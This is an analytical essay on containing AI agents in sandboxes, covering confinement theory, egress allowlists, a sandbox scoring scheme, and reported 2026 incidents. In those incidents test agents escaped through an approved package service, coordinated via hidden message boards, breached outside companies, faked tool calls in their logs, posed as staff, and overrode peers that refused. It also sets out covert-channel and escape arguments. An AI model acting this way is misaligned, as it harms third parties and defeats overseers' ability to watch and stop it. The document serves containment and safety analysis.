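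A sandbox can hold the whole agent or only the commands that the harness runs for the agent. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* favours keeping the harness outside, where a trusted program holds the credentials, the policy and the audit records. The sandbox then receives only the files for the current task. If the whole agent goes inside, the software that enforces the rules runs alongside code the model has written, a weakness Anthropic removed from its hosted service. Keeping the harness outside also has practical benefits. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* notes that when the agent's state is stored outside, the harness can restore it in a new container after the old one fails. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the model can begin work before any container has started.

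The main advantage of putting everything inside the sandbox is coverage. Anthropic warns that the sandbox around Claude Code's individual commands doesn't cover everything in a session. To put built-in tools, add-on tools and automatic scripts behind one boundary, the operator has to run all of Claude Code inside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* calls products that do this for an existing agent "wrappers" and attributes their appeal to the difficulty of adding security to an agent afterwards. But a wrapper doesn't fix flaws in what it contains. The survey found poorly protected file permissions in four agents, including Nvidia's wrapper, NemoClaw.

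The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the entire agent loop inside a virtual machine (VM). Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a planted instruction or a tired user can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. That version of Cowork had no such process, so no component could exempt a command. But whenever the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out of the VM and left code execution inside. It also moved locally installed add-on tools out, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases.

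Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal impact on security, because the VM still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. The VM does still restrict the code, but the harness, which reads everything the model writes, now runs on the user's own computer. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the harness's parsing software would once have gained access inside the VM, and could now gain it outside. The add-on tools now also have the same access as any other installed program. An operator can get the benefits of both arrangements by putting the harness in one sandbox and the code in another, but then has more software to maintain.

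Isolation can also hide what an agent is doing. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The VM that confined Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Babcock and colleagues count reliable observation as part of containment, so a stronger boundary can make an agent easier to confine but harder to observe.

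### The confinement problem

Even a perfectly enforced boundary needs openings. An agent that repairs a program must receive the program's files and return the changed ones, and it may also need to download libraries or log in to a service. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, the opening that failed was a proxy for downloading software packages.

Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied a similar difficulty with ordinary programs. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three types:

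- **Storage channels** use something the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The program could encode private data in the amount it charges. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".
- **Covert channels** were never intended to carry information at all.

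Teaching notes from the University of North Carolina give a simple example of a covert channel. The program computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while a cooperating program on the same machine monitors how busy the system is. Other programs add noise, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can still get the message through if the first program has any effect at all on how busy the system is.

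The simplest defence is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even innocent requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead that every program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. An agent whose add-on tools run outside the sandbox breaks this rule unless the operator has good reason to trust those tools. Lampson also required that the program remember nothing between calls, since it could otherwise store data from one call and deliver it later. The temporary files in claude.ai nearly meet this condition, but an agent with long-term memory doesn't. Anthropic expects attackers to exploit such memory, because an instruction planted there would load again every time the agent starts.

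Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system could, for instance, slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity so that its behaviour always looks the same from outside. He recognised that this might be inefficient and suggested, as an alternative, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Steven Lipner raised a similar concern about efficiency in his 1975 reply. As slides from Purdue University summarise it, operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but closing covert ones reduces performance unreasonably.

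Limiting the rate can still help. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a gigabyte of data would take about 250 years. A covert channel also needs a receiver who is watching and knows the code. For Lampson's customer, the obvious receiver was the program's owner. An AI would need something cooperating with it outside the sandbox, such as another copy of itself running on the same hardware.

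### Leaks through approved openings

In the two incidents from which Anthropic learned the most, data left by a route that was open to the agent rather than by a covert channel.

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its allowlist for egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, included their address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this to steal files. Instructions hidden in a file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The VM worked as designed, but the files still got out because the proxy that enforced the allowlist checked only the destination, which was approved.

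Anthropic now regards each entry on the allowlist as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because approving an address also approves every function available there. For example, an operator who approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries may also let it publish files there. Anthropic's deployment guide also warns that the default proxy in its process sandbox doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code inside may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

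To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy that passes a request to its servers only if the request carries the session token issued to that VM. The proxy runs inside the VM because a request from Cowork looks to the servers like one from any other customer. The code it restricts runs there too, so an agent that gained full control of the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic also noticed that its standard components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, held, while the proxy it had written itself failed. It therefore advises other developers to be wary of custom components. But in Dinaburg's test, the agent found new flaws in the software around an ordinary VM, even though that software had also survived years of human attackers.

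In the second incident, the phishing exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a prompt that made it send out credentials. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. A strict allowlist would have blocked this transfer because the data went to an unapproved address, but it couldn't have stopped the Cowork upload. Keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have protected them whatever the destination.

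Afterwards, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, which meant the discussion had unintentionally become an input to them. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### How much an answer can carry

Suppose an operator removes every network connection and lets the AI communicate only through answers that a person reads. If an answer can take *N* different forms, it can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information out of the sandbox.

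Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so they carry at most 20 bits. If the AI may instead write 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The whole reply then carries up to about 33,200 bits, or roughly four kilobytes, which is enough for more than a hundred 256-bit encryption keys.

Most sequences of tokens are gibberish that a reader would notice, so a message hidden in readable text has to be much shorter than this limit. But the calculation counts only the content of the answers. If the AI also controls when each answer arrives, and an observer can distinguish eight delays, each answer carries another three bits because log₂ 8 = 3. The twenty answers then carry up to 80 bits instead of 20. Lampson's approach would take the timing out of the AI's control, for instance by releasing every answer on a fixed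 schedule.

A tighter limit also makes the AI less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one chemical compound on an existing list of a million, but they can't describe a compound that isn't on it. A reply of 2,000 tokens could describe a new compound and how to make it, but it could also contain a short program. An operator who wants inventions from the AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume people will, has to allow longer replies.

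The bit count doesn't measure what a person does after reading the answer. Suppose an engineer asks whether a 50,000-line program is safe to run on the company's servers. The AI answers yes, which carries one bit, and the engineer runs the program. If the AI had found a flaw in the program that served its own ends, that one bit would be enough to get the flawed program onto the servers. With longer answers, the AI could also try to persuade the engineer.

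Lampson separated leakage from the danger that a program will injure its customer by failing to perform as advertised. He knew of no general technical solution to this second danger except certifying the program, but he observed that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. When a superintelligence gives advice that nobody can check, the customer may have that evidence but be unable to recognise it.

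### Scoring sandboxes

A strong VM may have an open network connection and passwords stored inside it, so a buyer learns little from the word "sandboxed". In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a developer writing as georgebuilds proposes scoring seven layers of protection separately. The project began in March 2026 and had scores for 26 products when the developer announced it.

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means that the confined program can ignore or avoid it. At 2, separate software enforces the limit and the program can't get around it from inside, though the operator can reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can weaken it during the session. A score of 4 is for structural limits, where the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox. For example, a program can't misuse a network card that the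 sandbox doesn't have. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust the control, and tags list which systems the product runs on.

The strength scores of three products show how uneven protection can be. E2B provides sandboxes based on Firecracker, and nono is a tool for confining agents on a user's own computer. A dash means the product doesn't address that layer.

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
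|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on memory and computing | 4 | – | – |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control over actions | – | 2 | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 3 |

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes how the taxonomy turns scores into judgements about particular threats. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. E2B and Claude Code fail this test because an agent in either can read the credentials, while nono passes.

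Georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. E2B with a policy tool called Warden scores 2 for credentials and also passes. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds that a layer that depends on the boundary around the code can't be stronger than that boundary, since an escape would bypass both.

The scores help find gaps such as exposed credentials, but they are less reliable for predicting which sandboxes will hold. Before its fix, Cowork would probably have passed the test for data theft because it exposed only the attached folders, sent its traffic through a proxy and kept the user's credentials outside the VM. The files still left through an approved address. The scale also gives its top score of 4 to boundaries enforced by the processor's virtualisation features, so the ordinary VM that Dinaburg's agent escaped would seem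 to score the same as Firecracker.

TechRadar's contributor identifies two other gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or replacing stolen credentials. Its logging score reflects whether records exist and how hard they are to alter, but not how quickly a person learns that something is wrong. He also notes that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation. According to the scoring guide, such scores are preliminary and should not be used as a security audit. He could score little of the environment that OpenAI's agents had escaped from, because the public accounts described it as "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism.

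## What failed when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

Early accounts of OpenAI's July 2026 incident gave too little detail about the sandbox to judge it. That changed on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report with a dated log of what its agents did and when its staff noticed. The same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. Other AI companies also disclosed breaches, so by November there were several cases to compare.

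### A test with one approved way out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a specified flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The internal model did most of what followed.

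Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a shared package service that it hosted itself. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory also doesn't isolate its users from one another, so an agent could see traces of what other agents were fetching.

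### Three warnings before the breach

The trouble began during training, two months earlier. In May some agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and they looked for other ways to get them. On 12 May one agent left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board, which in Lampson's terms is a storage channel. The credential OpenAI had given them was enough to do this without exploiting a software flaw. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact the internet for them.

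In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, still did not know how much the message board mattered.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Agents had gained administrator rights in Artifactory the day before. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff nevertheless decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's staff had identified the message board twice before July, but the people in charge of incident response had not understood what it meant.

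The third warning came late on 4 July, when Artifactory went down because the agents had sent it too much traffic. Responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again and built a new message board by a different mechanism.

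OpenAI had repaired the service, but it was still testing a model it had trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. When OpenAI later reviewed that training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing the infrastructure around them, and that such probing increased during one training run. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. A leaky sandbox is therefore a bigger problem in training than in ordinary use, because the model can learn to look for leaks and will keep looking after engineers close the first one.

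### The breach and its discovery

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. It then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The controls did allow traffic to Artifactory, and the agent got out by exploiting further flaws in that software.

The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents combined stolen access with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets, and began running their own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. In total they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

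Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

The discovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, according to OpenAI's log. The alert was about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, which by then was under attack itself. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring software. At 15:59 they took control of an underlying server through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert and eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access.

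### Why 700 agents joined an attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more computation for reasoning.

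Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about a check they expected the benchmark's grader to make. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they then spent much of their effort on ways to deceive that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make the check, so the attack gained them nothing. Early news coverage had instead explained the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, and OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

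The message board also made the agents more capable. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks because the results might help the others. One agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical", but their refusals had little effect. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began and had been there at least four hours quickly joined in.

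The agents also interfered with the records. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that an agent had faked at least one tool call in about 7% of them, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes they found were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the two reports describe different runs. Haldar's complaint about faked tool calls was justified for at least some of the records. Babcock and colleagues' definition of containment includes reliable observation, so containment failed in a second way.

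Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its response from their review. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but most of the evidence about which safeguards would have worked comes from OpenAI.

### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the public internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes cases like OpenAI's, where models exploited flaws to get out, from cases where a configuration error left a connection open even though the models' instructions described a simulation. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* puts the incidents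 at Anthropic, Meta and Google in the second group.

In Meta's case, an independent testing firm called Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta says this wasn't a sandbox escape, which is accurate because no barrier stood between the model and the internet, but the distinction made no difference to the affected company.

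Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This figure is better evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions when they can reach real websites than of how well any sandbox holds. It suggests that such behaviour is too common for an operator to treat as a freak event. If runs were independent, an 8% rate would mean about an 81% chance of at least one unauthorised action in 20 runs.

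OpenAI kept finding more activity as it reviewed its own agents, and by 26 September it had notified over 100 outside organisations that its models might have bypassed their controls or otherwise affected them. Some agents had turned public wiki pages into message boards. On 20 September, an agent in training used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach a chatbot outside OpenAI. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI responded by pausing further training runs of its latest internal model.

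In another case, in October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety testing company, told agents to find the official answers to problems in the FrontierMath benchmark that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them turned to the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, and sent it 36,411 requests in three hours on 20 October, more than three per second. When Epoch AI's staff noticed and opened a hotline for the agents, the agents sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch AI employees in some of them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events that month and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

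After the first event, Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that several agents still looked for the real site and got past a series of network restrictions. They also turned a cache of software packages into a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents had done. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI hasn't verified this, and that the model's built-in safeguards were on. If the safeguards were on, agents can behave this way without an operator first removing them.

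### What a better harness would have stopped

The cases have different causes, so the same remedy wouldn't have worked for all of them.

| Case | Main cause | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | flaws in an approved package service, then a slow response | no shared service, or an earlier halt |
| OpenAI, September | an approved channel, DNS | closing or tightly limiting the channel |
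| Anthropic, Meta and Google | wrong configuration | a network rule admitting only the test machines |
| Trajectory Labs, October | internet access left on by design, then approved channels | full isolation from the start |
| UK AI Security Institute | agents able to act on the live internet | limits on which sites they could affect |

The configuration errors are the easiest to prevent. A test should begin with a short list of the machines the agents may contact, enforced by software they can't change. If somebody leaves a connection open, traffic to any machine not on the list still fails. The list has to be enforced at the network, not only when the harness dispatches a tool call, because agents in a security test need a shell, and a shell command can open connections that a check at dispatch would miss.

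The same rule wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's July incident, because Artifactory was on the list of permitted destinations and approving a destination permits anything that can be done there. The harness could have blocked dangerous actions at dispatch. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on a set of runs from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI had turned such safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and its cyber classifiers would have flagged the test itself. But a reviewer that blocked only attacks on systems outside the test would not have affected the measurement.

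OpenAI also measured how often its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100. The measurement doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness, and instructions change only what a model attempts. A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough to prevent the attack. If participation had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. A single agent found the 14 credentials, and a single agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Seven agents would have made slower progress, but even when a harness makes attacks rarer, the operator still depends on the sandbox to contain the rest.

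### Was it just a bad sandbox?

The chief executive of Coder calls the escape "a red herring" in his TechRadar article. He argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and easy to break out of, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. He points out that the agents got around a proxy, which is a weaker barrier than one enforced below the application level.

Much in OpenAI's report supports Green. Many sandboxes shared a credential, the package service had internet access, and agents could see one another's activity there. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, it didn't fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. The agents used a publicly known flaw of that kind on 19 July. His explanation fits the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases even better, because in those cases a connection that should have been closed was open.

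It fits less well with how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it by combining several flaws that nobody had reported. Some also broke out of their containers, which are the kind of barrier that Coder's chief executive prefers, below the level of applications. On 9 July the outbound network controls stopped an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox. The controls failed only because they made an exception for Artifactory. OpenAI could have removed the exception, but then agents couldn't have installed packages from Artifactory. Removing it would have been a decision about what the agents were allowed to do, and a more careful version of the same design might still have failed.

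His argument about what happens after a failure is stronger. He argues that people are too slow for any company to rely on them alone to trigger a shutdown, and he wants automatic shutdowns built into the infrastructure. According to OpenAI's log, people had the information they needed on 27 June but let the test continue, a decision that a stronger sandbox wouldn't have corrected.

### Do better models make containment harder?

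Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face* that sandboxes get less reliable as models improve, because people make mistakes when they write sandbox software and the models inside are getting better at finding them. She also mentions escapes in which AI coding tools got trusted software outside the sandbox to run their code, rather than breaking the sandbox directly.

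The agents' quick recovery in July supports her view. OpenAI closed one route, and two days after the repairs the agents had another. But the two OpenAI models were similar in size, and the one that did most of the damage had been trained for persistence and collaboration, unlike the other. Participation also rose when the models were allowed more reasoning. This suggests that persistence, time and the number of agents contributed at least as much as skill. The effect of general ability can't be isolated, because nobody ran a weaker and a stronger model under otherwise identical conditions.

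The misconfigured tests add little to her case, because a much weaker model could have used an open internet connection too. The weaker model might not have known how to break into a company afterwards, so in those cases greater ability increases the damage after the failure.

Olson proposes running the most powerful systems behind an air gap, on computers with no connection to the internet. She thinks this would almost certainly have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. That seems right, because every route they used passed through a machine with internet access. She acknowledges that an air gap would slow work, raise costs and make tests less realistic. In the last phase of the Trajectory Labs experiment, the company isolated agents completely from the internet, and some still tried to disable a mock control that appeared to be blocking the network.

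### Many sandboxes, one shared service

Green points out that Artifactory was the agents' only permitted route out of their sandboxes, and that they also used it to meet and divide up their work. If 1,200 sandboxes all depend on one service, a single failure can open all of them, though an operator may assume that 1,200 separate barriers would have to fail.

If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its sandbox alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and on average 1.2 agents escape. If the first to succeed can describe its method to the others, all 1,200 may escape. Adding sandboxes then makes the system less safe, because each one comes with another agent searching for a flaw that all the agents can use.

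The evidence for this explanation is stronger than for the other two. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other projects to join them. In October, agents in a different company's experiment, reportedly running on a different developer's model, also met in a store of software packages. Package services are an obvious meeting place because nearly every coding agent needs one, and keeping a single shared copy takes few resources.

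This explanation doesn't cover the Anthropic and Meta breaches, where an open connection was enough. It also depends on the agents acting on notes from strangers. If they had all ignored those notes, the shared service would still have given some of them a way out, but the others would have had to find it themselves.

### What the operators changed

OpenAI began its response on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym, initially denying all outbound network access from the sandboxes, and removing Artifactory from that research environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using the internal model's family and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It could stop all use because the weights had stayed on its own hardware.

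OpenAI's permanent changes cover the shared service as well as the individual sandbox. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that breaking one doesn't open the other. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It delayed its largest planned training run while it tested these controls.

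OpenAI made equally large changes to monitoring. Its software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour. Detection would also have been easy because, as Wijk and colleagues found, the agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning.

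For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the 19 July alert and someone had responded immediately, the test would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule would also have stopped the 27 June run if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody responds.

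The 20 September event came less than a month after OpenAI described these measures. The new controls still left a channel an agent could use to reach the outside, but this time OpenAI caught the agent and paused training.

Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, after its October experiments. It admitted that it had not asked Epoch AI's permission or put enough protections in place. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity, because its own agents had only been looking for answers to mathematics problems.

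## The argument that a superintelligence would get out, and the replies

The agents that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were much weaker than a superintelligence, and OpenAI could still shut them down afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect a superintelligence to get out too, and they doubt that anyone could shut it down once it had. Their argument has four premises:

1. People design, build and run every sandbox.
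2. People overlook flaws in the things they build.
3. A superintelligence can find flaws that the builders can't.
4. A single escape may be impossible to undo.

If all of these are true, the operator has to stop every escape attempt, because one success is enough for the AI to get out. Nearly everyone accepts that the people who build sandboxes make mistakes. They disagree about how much a superintelligence could do with those mistakes, and about whether the operator would get a second chance.

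### Strategies that nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he expects a superintelligence to win. A spectator who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. By the same reasoning, people could expect a superintelligence to escape without knowing how.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, makes a more cautious version of this point. He thinks the central difficulty in restricting an AI's options is that it might use strategies people could neither anticipate nor detect in progress. For example, an AI might add a small weakness to each of fifty programs, where each change looks like ordinary code and all fifty are needed to cause the harm. Carlsmith lists four things that make the difficulty worse: checking may take too many resources to cover enough of the AI's actions, it may come too late, the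 AI may work against the safety measures, and people find it hard to understand what goes on inside the AI.

A superintelligence might not need a flaw in the sandbox to get out. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Even in a perfect box, it could try to win its release through bribery, blackmail or a show of goodwill, or by giving answers whose effects eventually led somebody to release it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

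Carlsmith sees promise in restrictions such as limiting an AI's capabilities, overseeing it, and making its surroundings harder to attack. But he thinks that doing this well enough for a superintelligence would probably take intellectual work of superhuman quality, which people would have to get from AI systems they could trust. Relying on untrusted AI for that work seems to him "extremely dicey". His view is weaker than the hypothesis in *Option control* that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence, because the help might come from many lesser systems working together. Carlsmith expects restrictions to be most useful for AI that isn't yet superintelligent. He thinks that by the time developers build a superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motivations.

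### Whether an escape can be undone

An AI that copied its weights to computers in many countries would be much harder to stop than OpenAI's agents, whose weights never left the company's hardware. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined the technical tools for fighting an AI that has already spread around the world and concluded that existing ones are unlikely to be reliable. Disrupting the internet on a large scale might slow such an AI down, but it would also damage essential services and probably wouldn't work completely, because the internet has so many spare routes. AI programs built to hunt the rogue one are still speculative and could themselves get out of control.

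These findings support the premise about irreversibility only for escapes in which the weights get out too. How far the weights could spread depends on how much hardware a superintelligence would need, which nobody knows. If it needed a large data centre, it could run in few places. An AI could also do permanent harm without copying itself, for example by causing deaths before anyone cut the power.

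### A million attempts

The claim that an AI has to succeed only once often comes with a calculation. Suppose that each attempt to escape has a probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each escape attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the AI makes a million attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. At one attempt per second, a million attempts would take less than twelve days.

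This calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. The software around an agent either contains a flaw that the agent can reach and use, or it doesn't, and trying again doesn't change that. Let *q* be the probability that such a flaw exists, and *r* the probability that a single attempt finds it if it exists. The probability of an escape within *n* attempts is then *q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]. In each row below, the first attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success.

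| Chance that a usable flaw exists (*q*) | Chance that one attempt finds it (*r*) | Chance of escape within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |

An operator with a sandbox like the one in the last row could let the agent try forever with little risk. But *q* depends on the agent as well as the sandbox. A superintelligence may be able to exploit a flaw that no human attacker could, so *q* rises with the agent's ability, and *r* probably does too.

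Sandboxes also change as their software is updated. If each update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 updates does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, again about 63%. The same figure applies to 100 companies that each build a different sandbox with a 1% chance of such a flaw. Repeated independent chances therefore describe an industry that keeps building new sandboxes fairly well, though not one agent attacking a single unchanging sandbox.

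Independence also matters when operators put one barrier inside another. If three layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million (0.01³). But if the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting an administrator's password that opens all three, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, and strengthening the individual layers would hardly reduce it. OpenAI's sandboxes had a shared weakness of this kind in their package service.

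A superintelligence would have good reason to look for something the layers share. The 1% figure would also presumably come from tests with weaker attackers. If each layer failed half the time against a superintelligence, three independent layers would all fail together 12.5% of the time.

Bostrom later suggested adding redundancy in another way, by building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. This catches an oracle that lies when the others don't. But oracles that differ only slightly may have the same hidden aims and mislead people in the same way.

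### A proof that no program can recognise all harm

All these probabilities are guesses. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) offers a mathematical proof instead. The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

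Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*. The proof that no such test exists goes as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody has written Harm, and that it always gives the right answer in a finite time.
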